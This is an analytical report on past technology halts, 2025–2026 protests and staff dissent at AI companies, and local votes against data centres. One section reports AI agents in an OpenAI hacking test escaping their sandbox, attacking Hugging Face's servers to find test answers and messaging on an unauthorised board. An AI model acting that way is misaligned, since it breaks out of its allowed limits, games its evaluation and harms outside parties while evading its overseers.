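Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day*, citing a World Meteorological Organization (WMO) bulletin, reports that the treaty has eliminated more than 99% of the ozone-depleting substances it controls. The gases already in the air take decades to break down, so their amount over Antarctica has fallen by only about a third since its peak around 2000. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the latest full assessment, from 2022, projects that ozone will return to 1980 levels by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and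 2040 elsewhere. The next assessment is due at the end of 2026.

The size of the ozone hole in any single year is a poor guide to its recovery because weather also affects it. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade because of an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds around Antarctica. NASA's Paul Newman estimates that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger at 2000 chlorine levels (The Pulse of NH, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026).

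The treaty exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other products, on the assumption that only 0.5% escapes. In *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) find that continuing industrial emissions are slowing the ozone layer's recovery.

### SPICE

In 2006 Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland for work on ozone, published an essay that made geoengineering a respectable research subject. Scientists went from writing one or two papers a year on it to more than 50 a year by 2009, according to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023).

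SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering) was a British university project that studied whether a balloon could hold up a hose more than 20 km long that would spray particles from the top. As a first step, its engineers planned to pump 150 litres of water to a height of one kilometre over a field in Norfolk. Critics mostly accepted that the test was harmless but objected to what it might lead to.

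Stilgoe gives the dates in *Experiment Earth*. The research council that funded SPICE had made the test conditional on five criteria, including public consultation. In June 2011 a review panel found that the team had fully met only two, and on 7 September the panel's chair advised postponement. The team still announced the test a week later. On 23 September the researchers told the council that they expected a letter of protest, and that two of the project's engineers were co-inventors on a patent application for a similar system. The council decided that day to postpone. It announced the decision on 26 September, the date of the protest letter, which more than 50 organisations eventually signed.

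Matt Watson, the lead scientist, dropped the test on 26 April 2012 and explained why on 16 May, in The Reluctant Geoengineer's *Testbed news* (2012). He wrote that no international rules existed, that the patent application created a conflict of interest, and that settling both would take so long that the results would come too late to be useful.

Harrison estimates that protest contributed 10 to 30 points to the cancellation. SRM360, a website about reflecting sunlight, attributes the cancellation to the patent. The order of events supports the lower end of Harrison's range, because the panel's chair had advised delay before the campaigners sent their letter. But the council imposed the criteria partly because it expected controversy, so the possibility of protest may have mattered more than the letter. The rest of the SPICE research continued indoors.

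### SCoPEx

David Keith, a Harvard physicist, told the BBC that the SPICE test was misguided because the open questions were about control and environmental risk, not cost. He and the chemist Frank Keutsch planned an experiment called SCoPEx, which would have released a small amount of mineral dust about 20 km up and measured how it behaved. They wanted to fly the equipment without particles first, from Kiruna in northern Sweden, in June 2021. According to the Keutsch Group, researchers and companies made more than 300 stratospheric balloon flights in 2019, so the flight would have been routine in engineering terms.

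The Saami Council represents the indigenous people of northern Scandinavia, Finland and north-west Russia. Its president and the heads of three Swedish environmental groups wrote to Harvard's advisory committee to demand that the SCoPEx test flights be cancelled. Their letter, Saami Council's *SCoPEx plans for test flights at the Swedish Space Corporation in Kiruna* (2021), is dated 24 February 2021, although Harrison places it in 2022. They warned that if the world came to depend on the particles, it could never safely stop spraying them, and that the idea would weaken efforts to cut emissions. They also objected that the committee had no Swedish member and that nobody had consulted the Saami.

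The researchers offered to talk, but the council declined. Its vice-president, Åsa Larsson-Blind, said people would treat a dialogue as a negotiation, after which the tests could go ahead with some adjustments (Kahn and Levien, 2021, *SEAS Researchers Postpone Test Flight for Controversial Geoengineering Project To Block Sun*). Cambridge's review board had accepted that kind of bargain over recombinant DNA in 1977.

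On 31 March, five weeks after the letter, the state-owned Swedish Space Corporation called off the flight with Harvard's agreement. The team considered moving to the United States but never flew. It suspended work in August 2023, and Keutsch ended the project in March 2024, according to Shaw and Stock's *An Update on SCoPEx*.

Harrison's estimate of 30 to 60 points for the influence of protest seems fair for the 2021 flight, and perhaps low. The end of the project had more causes. Keith had left for the University of Chicago, and Keutsch said in Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down* that it was time to pursue other research. But Keith also blamed critical news coverage and pressure from activists when he spoke to Frumkin and Peng for *Controversial Harvard Geoengineering Project Abandoned After Advisory Committee Report*.

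Neither test had customers or revenue, and a university or a state-owned company that cares about its reputation can cancel a balloon flight without losing much. Harrison infers that the best time to protest against AI may have been the 2010s, when universities still did much of the research.

AI Impacts concludes that blocking experiments can also block use, because governments are unlikely to deploy a method that nobody has tested. It estimates that spraying would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and save the world trillions by mid-century. If those figures are even roughly right, governments will be more tempted to spray as the planet warms. Substitutes for CFCs, by contrast, removed most of the reason to cheat on the ban.

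### Whether the halt has lasted

The informal halt has only partly held. Nobody is known to have sprayed the stratosphere on a scale that could affect the climate, but scientists, governments and investors have become much more willing to pay for outdoor work.

Make Sunsets, an American start-up, began releasing balloons carrying sulphur dioxide in Mexico in 2022 and sold "cooling credits" for them. The Mexican government announced a ban in response. The company says it has released 213 balloons, according to DW. Its early flights each carried less than 10 grams of the gas, an amount an airliner emits in a few seconds.

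Stardust Solutions is a more serious challenge. It raised $60 million in October 2025 and planned outdoor experiments as early as April 2026, according to IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026). Countries in the UN biodiversity treaty have agreed not to use large-scale geoengineering, but the agreement does not explicitly prohibit small commercial tests. Stardust also has more reason than Harvard to ignore a critical letter, because its investors expect a return.

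Public money has returned too. ARIA, a British government research agency, is paying for five outdoor experiments. One of its projects will expose mineral dust to the stratosphere in a box beneath a balloon and bring it all back, according to SRM360's *Natural Materials for Stratospheric Aerosol Injection*. *Geoengineering the stratosphere*, by campaigners at Geoengineering Monitor, calculates that funding almost tripled in 2025 and says that public money made up the vast majority of the increase. But Stardust's investors supplied €50 million of the roughly €127 million in grants and investments it lists.

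Local opposition can still stop a test. In 2024 the city council of Alameda, California, voted unanimously to halt an experiment that sprayed sea salt from a retired aircraft carrier. The council had learned of the experiment from *The New York Times*. But attitudes among researchers have shifted. Hundreds had earlier signed a call for governments to stop funding solar geoengineering, but in October 2026 more than 250 people attended a three-day summit on the subject in Reykjavik, according to Heatmap's *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026).

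Tennessee banned geoengineering in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Much of the support for these laws comes from people who believe that aircraft trails are secret chemical spraying, which scientists have refuted. Wyoming's House rejected a similar bill 38 to 24 in February 2026. A year earlier, the same campaign had persuaded the state to end cloud seeding from aircraft, an older technique for increasing snowfall, although water managers wanted to keep it (Wyoming Public Media, *'Chemtrail' legislation ban is nixed, but cloud seeding approval moves forward*, 2026). Alaska is moving away from a ban and towards permits with close oversight, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Climate Permitting Works* (2026), which favours the change.

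## Protest and staff dissent aimed at AI companies

The Swedish Space Corporation cancelled Harvard's balloon flight five weeks after one letter of protest. Campaigners against frontier AI have written to far richer companies and fasted and marched outside their offices, usually without getting an answer. Since 2018 some of the companies' employees have also objected, and executives have answered them more often.

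### Pause letters, blocked doors and hunger strikes

In March 2023, soon after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. *Activists launch hunger strikes outside Anthropic and DeepMind offices* (Thubron, 2025) reports more than 1,100 early signatories, and the total later passed 30,000, including leading researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, an online explainer, reports that Elon Musk was the only head of an AI company to support the letter. He founded another AI company, xAI, that same year. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not yet training GPT-5, but he also criticised the letter. No laboratory announced a pause in response.

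Campaigners founded PauseAI that year to demand a halt to frontier development. It forbids its members to break the law, and its early protests were tiny. Holly Elmore, who runs the American branch, explained that people who understand the issue "tend to not like protesting", according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. Stop AI, which wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence, accepts arrest. KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters* reports that police arrested three of its supporters for trespassing outside OpenAI in February 2025. That November, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat that its security staff linked to an activist, reportedly a senior member of Stop AI. Both groups condemned violence.

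On 1 September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a founder of Stop AI, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices and asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to stop all frontier AI work. A few days later Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London, where Denys Sheremet joined him. Trazzi stopped after about a week, after he had fainted and two doctors had advised him to eat, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers on two continents call for an end to AI* (2025). Neither company met the strikers' demands.

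The next month the Future of Life Institute published another statement, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The signatories ranged from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to President Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, but no head of a leading AI company signed.

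### The marches of 2026

On 28 February 2026 PauseAI and a new group, Pull the Plug, marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. Pull the Plug wants citizens' assemblies with legal power to decide how AI develops. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes a mixed crowd of illustrators worried about their income and many others worried about data centres and water.

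Trazzi's group, Stop the AI Race, marched in San Francisco in March and again on 11 July. Its single demand, according to Financial Express (2026), is that the head of every major laboratory publicly commit to pausing frontier development if every other major laboratory in the world credibly does the same. The group's proposal would stop the training of more capable models, including in China, but let people keep using existing ones, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*.

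The later protests had broader demands. On 17 September marchers urged the mayor to declare an AI state of emergency and called on staff at OpenAI and Anthropic to resign, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026). Torrez's *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (2026) covered the same event for local television. On 20 October Irreplaceable, a group that climate activists and union and civil rights leaders launched in August, held rallies in 50 cities and on college campuses to press Congress for regulation, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026).

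Two groups rallied outside Anthropic on 19 November, the day its shares began trading. One was Ban RSI (recursive self-improvement), according to UA.News' *US protests target Anthropic after record IPO*, which relays a Guardian report. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* reports that several former employees of AI companies took part. Members of Stop AI then blocked the entrance, and police arrested four of them at the building owner's request, according to KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*.

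| Protest | Turnout | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| London, 28 February | About 300 at the peak | Transformer |
| London, 28 February | 500 over the whole day | Pull the Plug, an organiser |
| San Francisco, March | Nearly 200 | Trazzi, the organiser |
| San Francisco, 11 July | Over 200 | San Francisco Chronicle |
| San Francisco, 11 July | About 400 | Financial Express |
| San Francisco, 17 September | "Dozens" | Africanews |
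| San Francisco, 17 September | About two dozen | Torrez |
| San Francisco, 20 October | About two dozen | KQED |
| San Francisco, 19 November | About three dozen by 11:00 | The Guardian |
| San Francisco, 19 November | More than 100 | IBTimes UK |

Protest crowds did not grow as alarm about AI increased. The London and July marches were on Saturdays and the later ones on working days, which probably explains some of the difference in turnout. Still, only a couple of dozen people came on 17 September, the same week that the heads of the leading companies were publicly discussing whether to slow down.

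### What a conditional pause would require

A conditional promise is easier to obtain than a unilateral one because it commits no one to anything until everyone else has made it too. In January 2026 a Bloomberg journalist asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would back a collective pause, and he answered, "I think so." Four months earlier Trazzi had fasted outside his office to seek a promise of that kind. The hunger strike may have helped prompt journalists to ask about a pause, though they had other reasons to ask.

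The difficulty is in pausing "credibly". Suppose, with invented figures, that six companies have all promised to pause and each has a 10% chance of secretly carrying on. Each company then faces a 41% chance that at least one of its five rivals is cheating, which is a strong reason to cheat as well. If inspectors cut each company's chance of carrying on undetected to 1%, that figure falls to about 5%. Protesters can push an executive to promise a pause, but they cannot provide the inspections needed to make the promise credible.

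### How many people a protest needs

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that about 53% of the mainly non-violent ones succeeded, against 26% of the violent ones. Chenoweth later noticed that none of the campaigns had failed when at least 3.5% of the population actively took part at their peak, a threshold that campaigners often quote. In the United States that would be about 12 million people, or 30,000 times the largest estimate for July's march.

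But those campaigns were trying to bring down a government or win a territory's independence, and nobody has shown that the threshold applies to campaigns for a change of policy, let alone to campaigns against a company. In 2020 Chenoweth published cautions about the figure, describing it as a rule of thumb and noting two exceptions, Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain from 2011. Many campaigns have won with far fewer people. The 1982 nuclear freeze rally in New York drew about 0.4% of Americans.

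Chenoweth and Stephan argue that large non-violent campaigns tend to win because soldiers, officials and business owners stop cooperating with the ruler. This explanation may be more useful here than their numerical result. An AI company needs the cooperation of its researchers, big customers and investors, and a few hundred of the right researchers might matter more than a very large crowd.

Studies of protest tactics have had mixed results. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Omar Wasow examined Black-led protests in the 1960s and early 1970s and found that the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by about 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points in counties near non-violent protests. Violent protests in 1968 moved white voters towards the Republicans. Wasow used rainfall to estimate that effect, because rain keeps people off the streets regardless of their politics. In experiments by Brent Simpson,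 Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022), people became more sympathetic to a movement's moderate faction when another faction used radical tactics such as blocking traffic.

Social Change Lab, a British group that researches protest, found a similar effect in a real campaign. Insulate Britain's road blockades were unpopular, but they made home insulation a far more prominent issue, and moderate groups then won policy changes, Transformer reports. This evidence suggests that Stop AI's sit-ins could help PauseAI, while an act of violence would probably hurt both.

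The writer Anton Leicht argues against building a mass movement, expecting simplistic slogans to take it over and push policymakers towards bad proposals. One sign at the October rally read "Water For People, Not Data Centers", a concern that has little to do with loss of control over AI. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI in Britain, takes hope from the campaign against the slave trade. That campaign took 20 years, from the founding of its committee in 1787 to the Act of 1807, so it offers limited reassurance to anyone who expects dangerous AI systems within five years.

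### What Google's staff won in 2018, and lost

In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, the Pentagon drone programme, and several resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. No other staff protest at an AI company has forced such a clear retreat.

*UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google removed the promise from its website in February 2025. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", although more than 600 employees had signed a letter against the deal. Maven had continued with other contractors, and Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* cites reports that American forces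 used it to choose targets in the Iran war. The protesters had changed which companies supplied Maven, and had changed Google's own conduct for seven years.

Google could withdraw the promise because it was a company policy, not a contract, much like the Nottingham hosiers' agreement of 1811. Its staff had also become easier to ignore. Current and former employees told Nolan that cost-cutting and layoffs had weakened their position. In 2024 Google dismissed 28 people who had protested against Project Nimbus, its contract with Israel, according to The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026).

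### A union at DeepMind

In May 2026 workers at DeepMind's London office tried to regain some of this influence by forming what would be the first union at a frontier AI laboratory. The Communication Workers Union reported that 98% of its members there had backed the bid, but the vote covered only those members, not the office's whole staff of more than 1,000. The workers wanted Google to restore the 2018 promise, end the Israeli and American militaries' use of its AI, set up an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds.

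Google declined on 20 May to voluntarily recognise a union for DeepMind's UK staff and offered talks through the state mediation service, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). In *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026), the union, CWU, called the offer a historic first. Staff still had not voted on 1 December, when Steinhorn wrote in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) that a ballot of 1,200 people was coming soon. A majority of those voting would be enough to win.

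Even if the organisers win recognition, they might not gain the right to bargain over military contracts, which they care about most. Under UK government guidance, compulsory recognition gives a union the right to bargain over pay, hours and holidays. Military contracts are not on that list, as DeepMind's management has argued to its staff. An employer may agree to discuss more, but the union would need some other way to compel it.

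Organisers have suggested a "research strike", in which staff would refuse work likely to improve core products such as Gemini but continue their other work. Google would lose ground to its rivals, though it would lose no sales at first because Gemini's customers would notice nothing. At METR's doubling rate for time horizons, a company whose progress stopped for one month would end that month about 18% behind where it would otherwise have been. A research strike would therefore put pressure on a company through competition, which is also the usual reason for not pausing alone.

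It also limits what such a strike could achieve. Staff who want Google to drop a contract only need to make the contract cost more than it brings in. But if staff went on strike because they fear the AI race itself, they would hand the lead to OpenAI or Anthropic unless employees there stopped work too. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that American researchers worry more about human extinction than about military customers. That difference might make a joint strike harder to organise, or it might give the Americans their own reason to strike.

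The organisers have already had a smaller success. Sofia Liguori, a researcher and union supporter, resigned over military contracts and published DeepMind's employment terms, which barred staff for life from criticising the company. Steinhorn reports that the company then began looking at ways to amend the clause, including for existing staff.

### The escape of July 2026 and the staff letter

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing on hacking tasks had broken out of their locked environment. About 1,200 agents had escaped, roughly 95% of them running an unreleased research model, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight. Hundreds attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers to the test. They also exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI paused part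 of its training and its work on Astra, its next major model.

A week later, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI might soon improve faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow progress, but did not yet ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan (2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) that many signatories did not want a pause, only the ability to have one.

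*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the letter's list of signatories, which had 1,134 names on 28 July. By 4 August there were more than 1,300, according to a statement in which the New Jersey congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed the letter (*STATEMENT*, Gottheimer's office, 2026). *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* (thezvi) reports that Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI researcher who signed, guessed that this was 8% to 10% of all staff at frontier laboratories. More people from inside the industry had signed the letter than had marched against the industry in any one city.

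The letter was an unusual form of staff dissent because company leaders supported it. Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter was aimed at Washington and put little pressure on any employer. Still, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, almost a quarter, withheld their names. Some of them must have thought signing was risky even though their chief executive had signed.

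### A resignation and an essay

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly on 8 September and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". The July break-in had sharpened his fears. According to a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times, employees at several companies responded by pressing executives for a pause, both in encrypted chats and in the office. Some had formed a Coalition of Concerned AI Staff to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, wrote that AI had a greater than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade.

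Altman told OpenAI's staff that week that he was willing to slow down alongside rivals. On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed with it the same day. Amodei proposed three steps, the first of which was to have independent evaluators work inside each company with nearly the same access as employees. Altman promised to bring such evaluators into OpenAI.

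Coxon's resignation plausibly made a private discussion public and brought in members of Congress from both parties. Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated way to pause in June, and Amodei had signed the July letter. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reports that the three companies had been talking for weeks. Without the resignation, the executives would probably have said something similar later, and perhaps more quietly.

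The statements also have less flattering explanations. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares, and cautious words committed them to little when each could wait for the others to act. Chinese state media noted that Amodei hoped to widen America's lead over China and called the plan a response to Chinese competition, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

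### The antitrust obstacle

American law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI business), arguing that an agreement to slow down would reduce the value of their subscriptions. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), they object only to rivals agreeing to slow down, not to a company slowing on its own. Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that their evidence is largely the executives' own public statements.

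This is awkward for Stop the AI Race. A chief executive who met the marchers' demand by publicly promising to pause if every rival did would give the plaintiffs more evidence. Each company could still pause on its own and hope the others followed, but it could not rely on them to do so.

Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a limited waiver. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one to start work on safety. Both may be right, because sharing test results or letting in the same evaluators restricts competition much less than jointly limiting training does. Holland & Knight advises that existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection and that companies may need new legislation. President Trump, whose administration would have to grant a waiver, responded to the discussion by calling the danger a hoax.

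### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR, which OpenAI had allowed to investigate the July break-in. He said a manager told him he was being dismissed over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said he heard that he had talked too much to outside safety groups, and denied sharing the company's intellectual property.

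OpenAI answered that an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information, and referred to "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and would go ahead with outside evaluators, as the researchers had urged in an open letter. In the letter, they also wrote that board members and senior executives had known of their outside contacts. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* also reports their explanation of another incident, that Wang opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it to an executive.

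OpenAI has published no evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which account is true. Both may be partly right, since the researchers may have broken a rule that managers would have enforced more gently against people who had not been warning publicly about the company's direction. Korbak suspected that the real reason was his months of complaints about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents are thinking. In any case, colleagues who deal with outside safety groups now have reason to be more careful, because they have not learned what is allowed. Coxon, by contrast, resigned at a time he chose.

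### What actually slowed down

Several models were delayed in 2026, and one was not released at all. The longest interruption to models already on sale came when Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks in the summer to comply with government export controls. Nolan reports that officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Protesters had no visible role in either decision.

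OpenAI halted some of its training because its agents had escaped, and it deactivated the research model that had been running most of them. It had nevertheless released GPT-6 Astra by early October. At the end of September it shelved the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done badly in alignment tests, according to Reuters. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and Anthropic also released new models that month. By early December no company had publicly committed to a conditional pause, and the standards body the companies had proposed had not been set up.

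Safety staff probably contributed to the decision to shelve the model, mostly through their ordinary work of designing tests and reporting that the model had failed them. Staff pressure very likely also helped win the promise of outside evaluators, the most concrete result of September. It is hard to find a release that the street protests delayed. Their most plausible achievement is popularising the idea of a conditional pause before the executives took it up, but Anthropic's staff and outside researchers had been discussing similar ideas independently.

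Accidents seem to have done more than either group. The July break-in stopped training at OpenAI within days, led Altman to talk about slowing down, and contributed to Coxon's departure. It fits the pattern of a warning event, except that insiders were already worried and organised enough to use it.

### When AI does the research

Axios reports that Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code by June. DeepMind's organisers told Steinhorn that staff should unionise now, before companies can claim that researchers are replaceable too. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that people should use their leverage before they lose it.

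Suppose, as a made-up example, that AI does 80% of a company's research and the human part takes a fifth of the current staff's time. If any fifth of the staff could do that work, a strike would need more than 80% of employees to stop the research. That seems far out of reach, since Wang estimates that 8% to 10% of staff signed a letter with no demands on their own employers.

If only a few people could do the remaining work, such as 50 researchers who choose which experiments to run, a company might depend on them heavily. They would have more influence than the whole staff has today, as long as models could not learn to choose experiments equally well. Their position would resemble that of the Wiltshire shearmen in 1802, except that they would also own valuable shares. Their wealth would make it easier to resign, but those who kept their shares would lose money if a strike slowed the company.

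Employees also have influence because they know things the public does not. This influence may outlast their ability to halt the work, since it needs only one person willing to speak. But if AI agents do most of the research, fewer people will see the experiments, and those who do will remember what happened at OpenAI in October. Outside evaluators could still provide some information because the company cannot fire them, although it can censor their reports, as Anthropic did with METR's.

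## Local votes against data centres

Marches outside AI companies in 2026 seldom drew more than a few hundred people, but opponents of data centres found supporters much more easily. On one weekend that July, they held 142 protests in 42 states, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026). They also had something to vote on, because companies need local permission to build.

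### What a town can refuse

A large data centre can take up hundreds of acres, often of farmland. Its developer usually has to ask a town council or county board to change the zoning, the local rules on what owners may build. The town may also supply cooling water and offer tax breaks. State officials decide much of the rest, including what utilities may charge and whether the developer can run gas turbines on the site. The federal government plays a limited part in approvals, according to *Bans and Moratoriums*, the AI Now Institute's guide for campaigners.

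In many towns residents can force a vote by collecting signatures. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, where OpenAI and Oracle have a campus under construction, 66% voted in April 2026 to require public approval of large tax deals. Officials can obstruct such votes. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* reports that a judge in Independence, Missouri, ruled that residents could not vote on a data centre's tax incentives, and that a clerk in Marana, Arizona, threw out about 2,800 signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the land. In Mason, Michigan, opponents petitioned against an ordinance they thought too weak. The council repealed it, cancelling the vote, and the mayor said the council could re-enact it at the next meeting.

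### Two years of growing opposition

Fortune (2025) reported a September 2025 poll in which 44% of Americans said they would welcome a data centre nearby. *Election Aftershocks* (Nieboer, 2026) cites polling by Heatmap and Embold in which support fell from 43% to 21% within a year. Other surveys found smaller majorities opposed, such as 55% in Ohio and 56% in Texas, partly because pollsters word the question differently.

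Axios' *Local opposition creates roadblocks for AI boom* (2026) reports that opponents blocked or delayed 20 projects worth about $96 billion in the second quarter of 2025, as counted by Data Center Watch, a research group that tracks local opposition. The group counted at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026 (Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*) and 45 worth $68 billion in the second. These totals exaggerate the effect on construction because they mix short delays with cancellations, and because developers announce far more projects than they will build. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres, says that requests to connect large projects to the American grid total more than a terawatt (1,000 gigawatts) and that the vast majority are highly speculative. When the utility company Exelon began screening out unserious applicants, its forecast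 of data centre demand fell by 40%.

Some officials lost their jobs. In Stokes County, North Carolina, primary voters ousted two commissioners days after they had approved a large project, Heatmap reported. Voters in Festus, Missouri, removed every council member who had backed a $6 billion data centre. In November, voters in Piqua, Ohio, recalled three city commissioners with at least 70% of the vote, and voters in nearby Urbana recalled their mayor.

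### State-wide pauses

Maine's legislature passed a state-wide moratorium on data centre construction in April 2026 that would have lasted until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state laws. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner argued that the pause would have ended plans for a data centre at a closed paper mill in Jay that once employed more than 1,000 people.

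On 14 July, New York became the first state to impose a pause. Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more for up to a year, unless the application was already complete (Reuters, *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium*, 2026). The order affected a small market, with about 205 megawatts of large data centres in operation, compared with 17,378 in Virginia (Getlen, *New York’s Temporary Data Center Moratorium Could Mean Permanent Losses*, 2026). The legislature had also passed a stricter bill covering sites above 20 megawatts, which was on its way to Hochul in early December (Dalban, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*, 2026).

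Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had courted AI projects for years, but in August he froze new data centre connections to the grid until officials had audited the requests. The requests totalled 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record peak demand, according to Reason's *Greg Abbott Once Called Texas the 'Epicenter' of AI* (2026). In September the state's environmental regulator also stopped issuing permits. It resumed work on them on 17 November, two weeks after Abbott lost his bid for another term.

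Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill in March to pause new AI data centres nationwide until laws protected workers, consumers and the environment. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that few people expected it to advance. Campaigners in Ohio wanted a constitutional amendment to ban data centres above 25 megawatts, but they needed 413,487 signatures by 1 July and postponed the attempt until 2027.

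### The votes of 3 November 2026

Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres that day and chose tighter limits in 40 of them, according to the National Law Review (2026), which published after officials had counted the votes on all 41. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that Ballotpedia, an online encyclopaedia of elections, also lists 41 measures for that date.

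Other counts are higher. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) gives 44 victories for restrictions and one defeat. Most of the difference probably comes from Wilmington, Ohio, where residents voted separately on the zoning of four parcels of land. Counting those votes as four measures instead of one changes the total from 40 victories in 41 measures to 43 in 44, which leaves one measure unexplained. It also raises Ohio's total from 18 to 21, the number FOX 2 Detroit uses. The total of 41 is the best documented. In every count, the restrictions lost only once, in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than 1,000 people, where voters rejected a rule requiring public hearings before the approval of large industrial projects.

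Ohio had the most measures. WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* lists the unofficial results, some of which appear below.

| Place in Ohio | What voters decided | Share for the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Perry | Developers who want tax incentives must back their promises on jobs and revenue with a bond | 87% |
| Granville | Ban on all data centres | 82% |
| Ashville | Rejection of the village's agreement with a developer | 82% |
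| Trenton | Ban above 25 megawatts | 80% |
| Urbana | Ban above 7.5 megawatts | 77% |
| Piqua | Ban above 25 megawatts | 67% |
| Grove City | City-wide vote on any project that is very large or uses a lot of power or water | 54.6% |

Elsewhere, one Kansas measure imposed a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and some towns adopted halts of about 180 days. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) therefore wrongly reports that voters everywhere except Harwood banned construction or halted all planned facilities. In June, Monterey Park in California had gone further than most of these places by banning data centres permanently, in a vote of 10,321 to 1,362.

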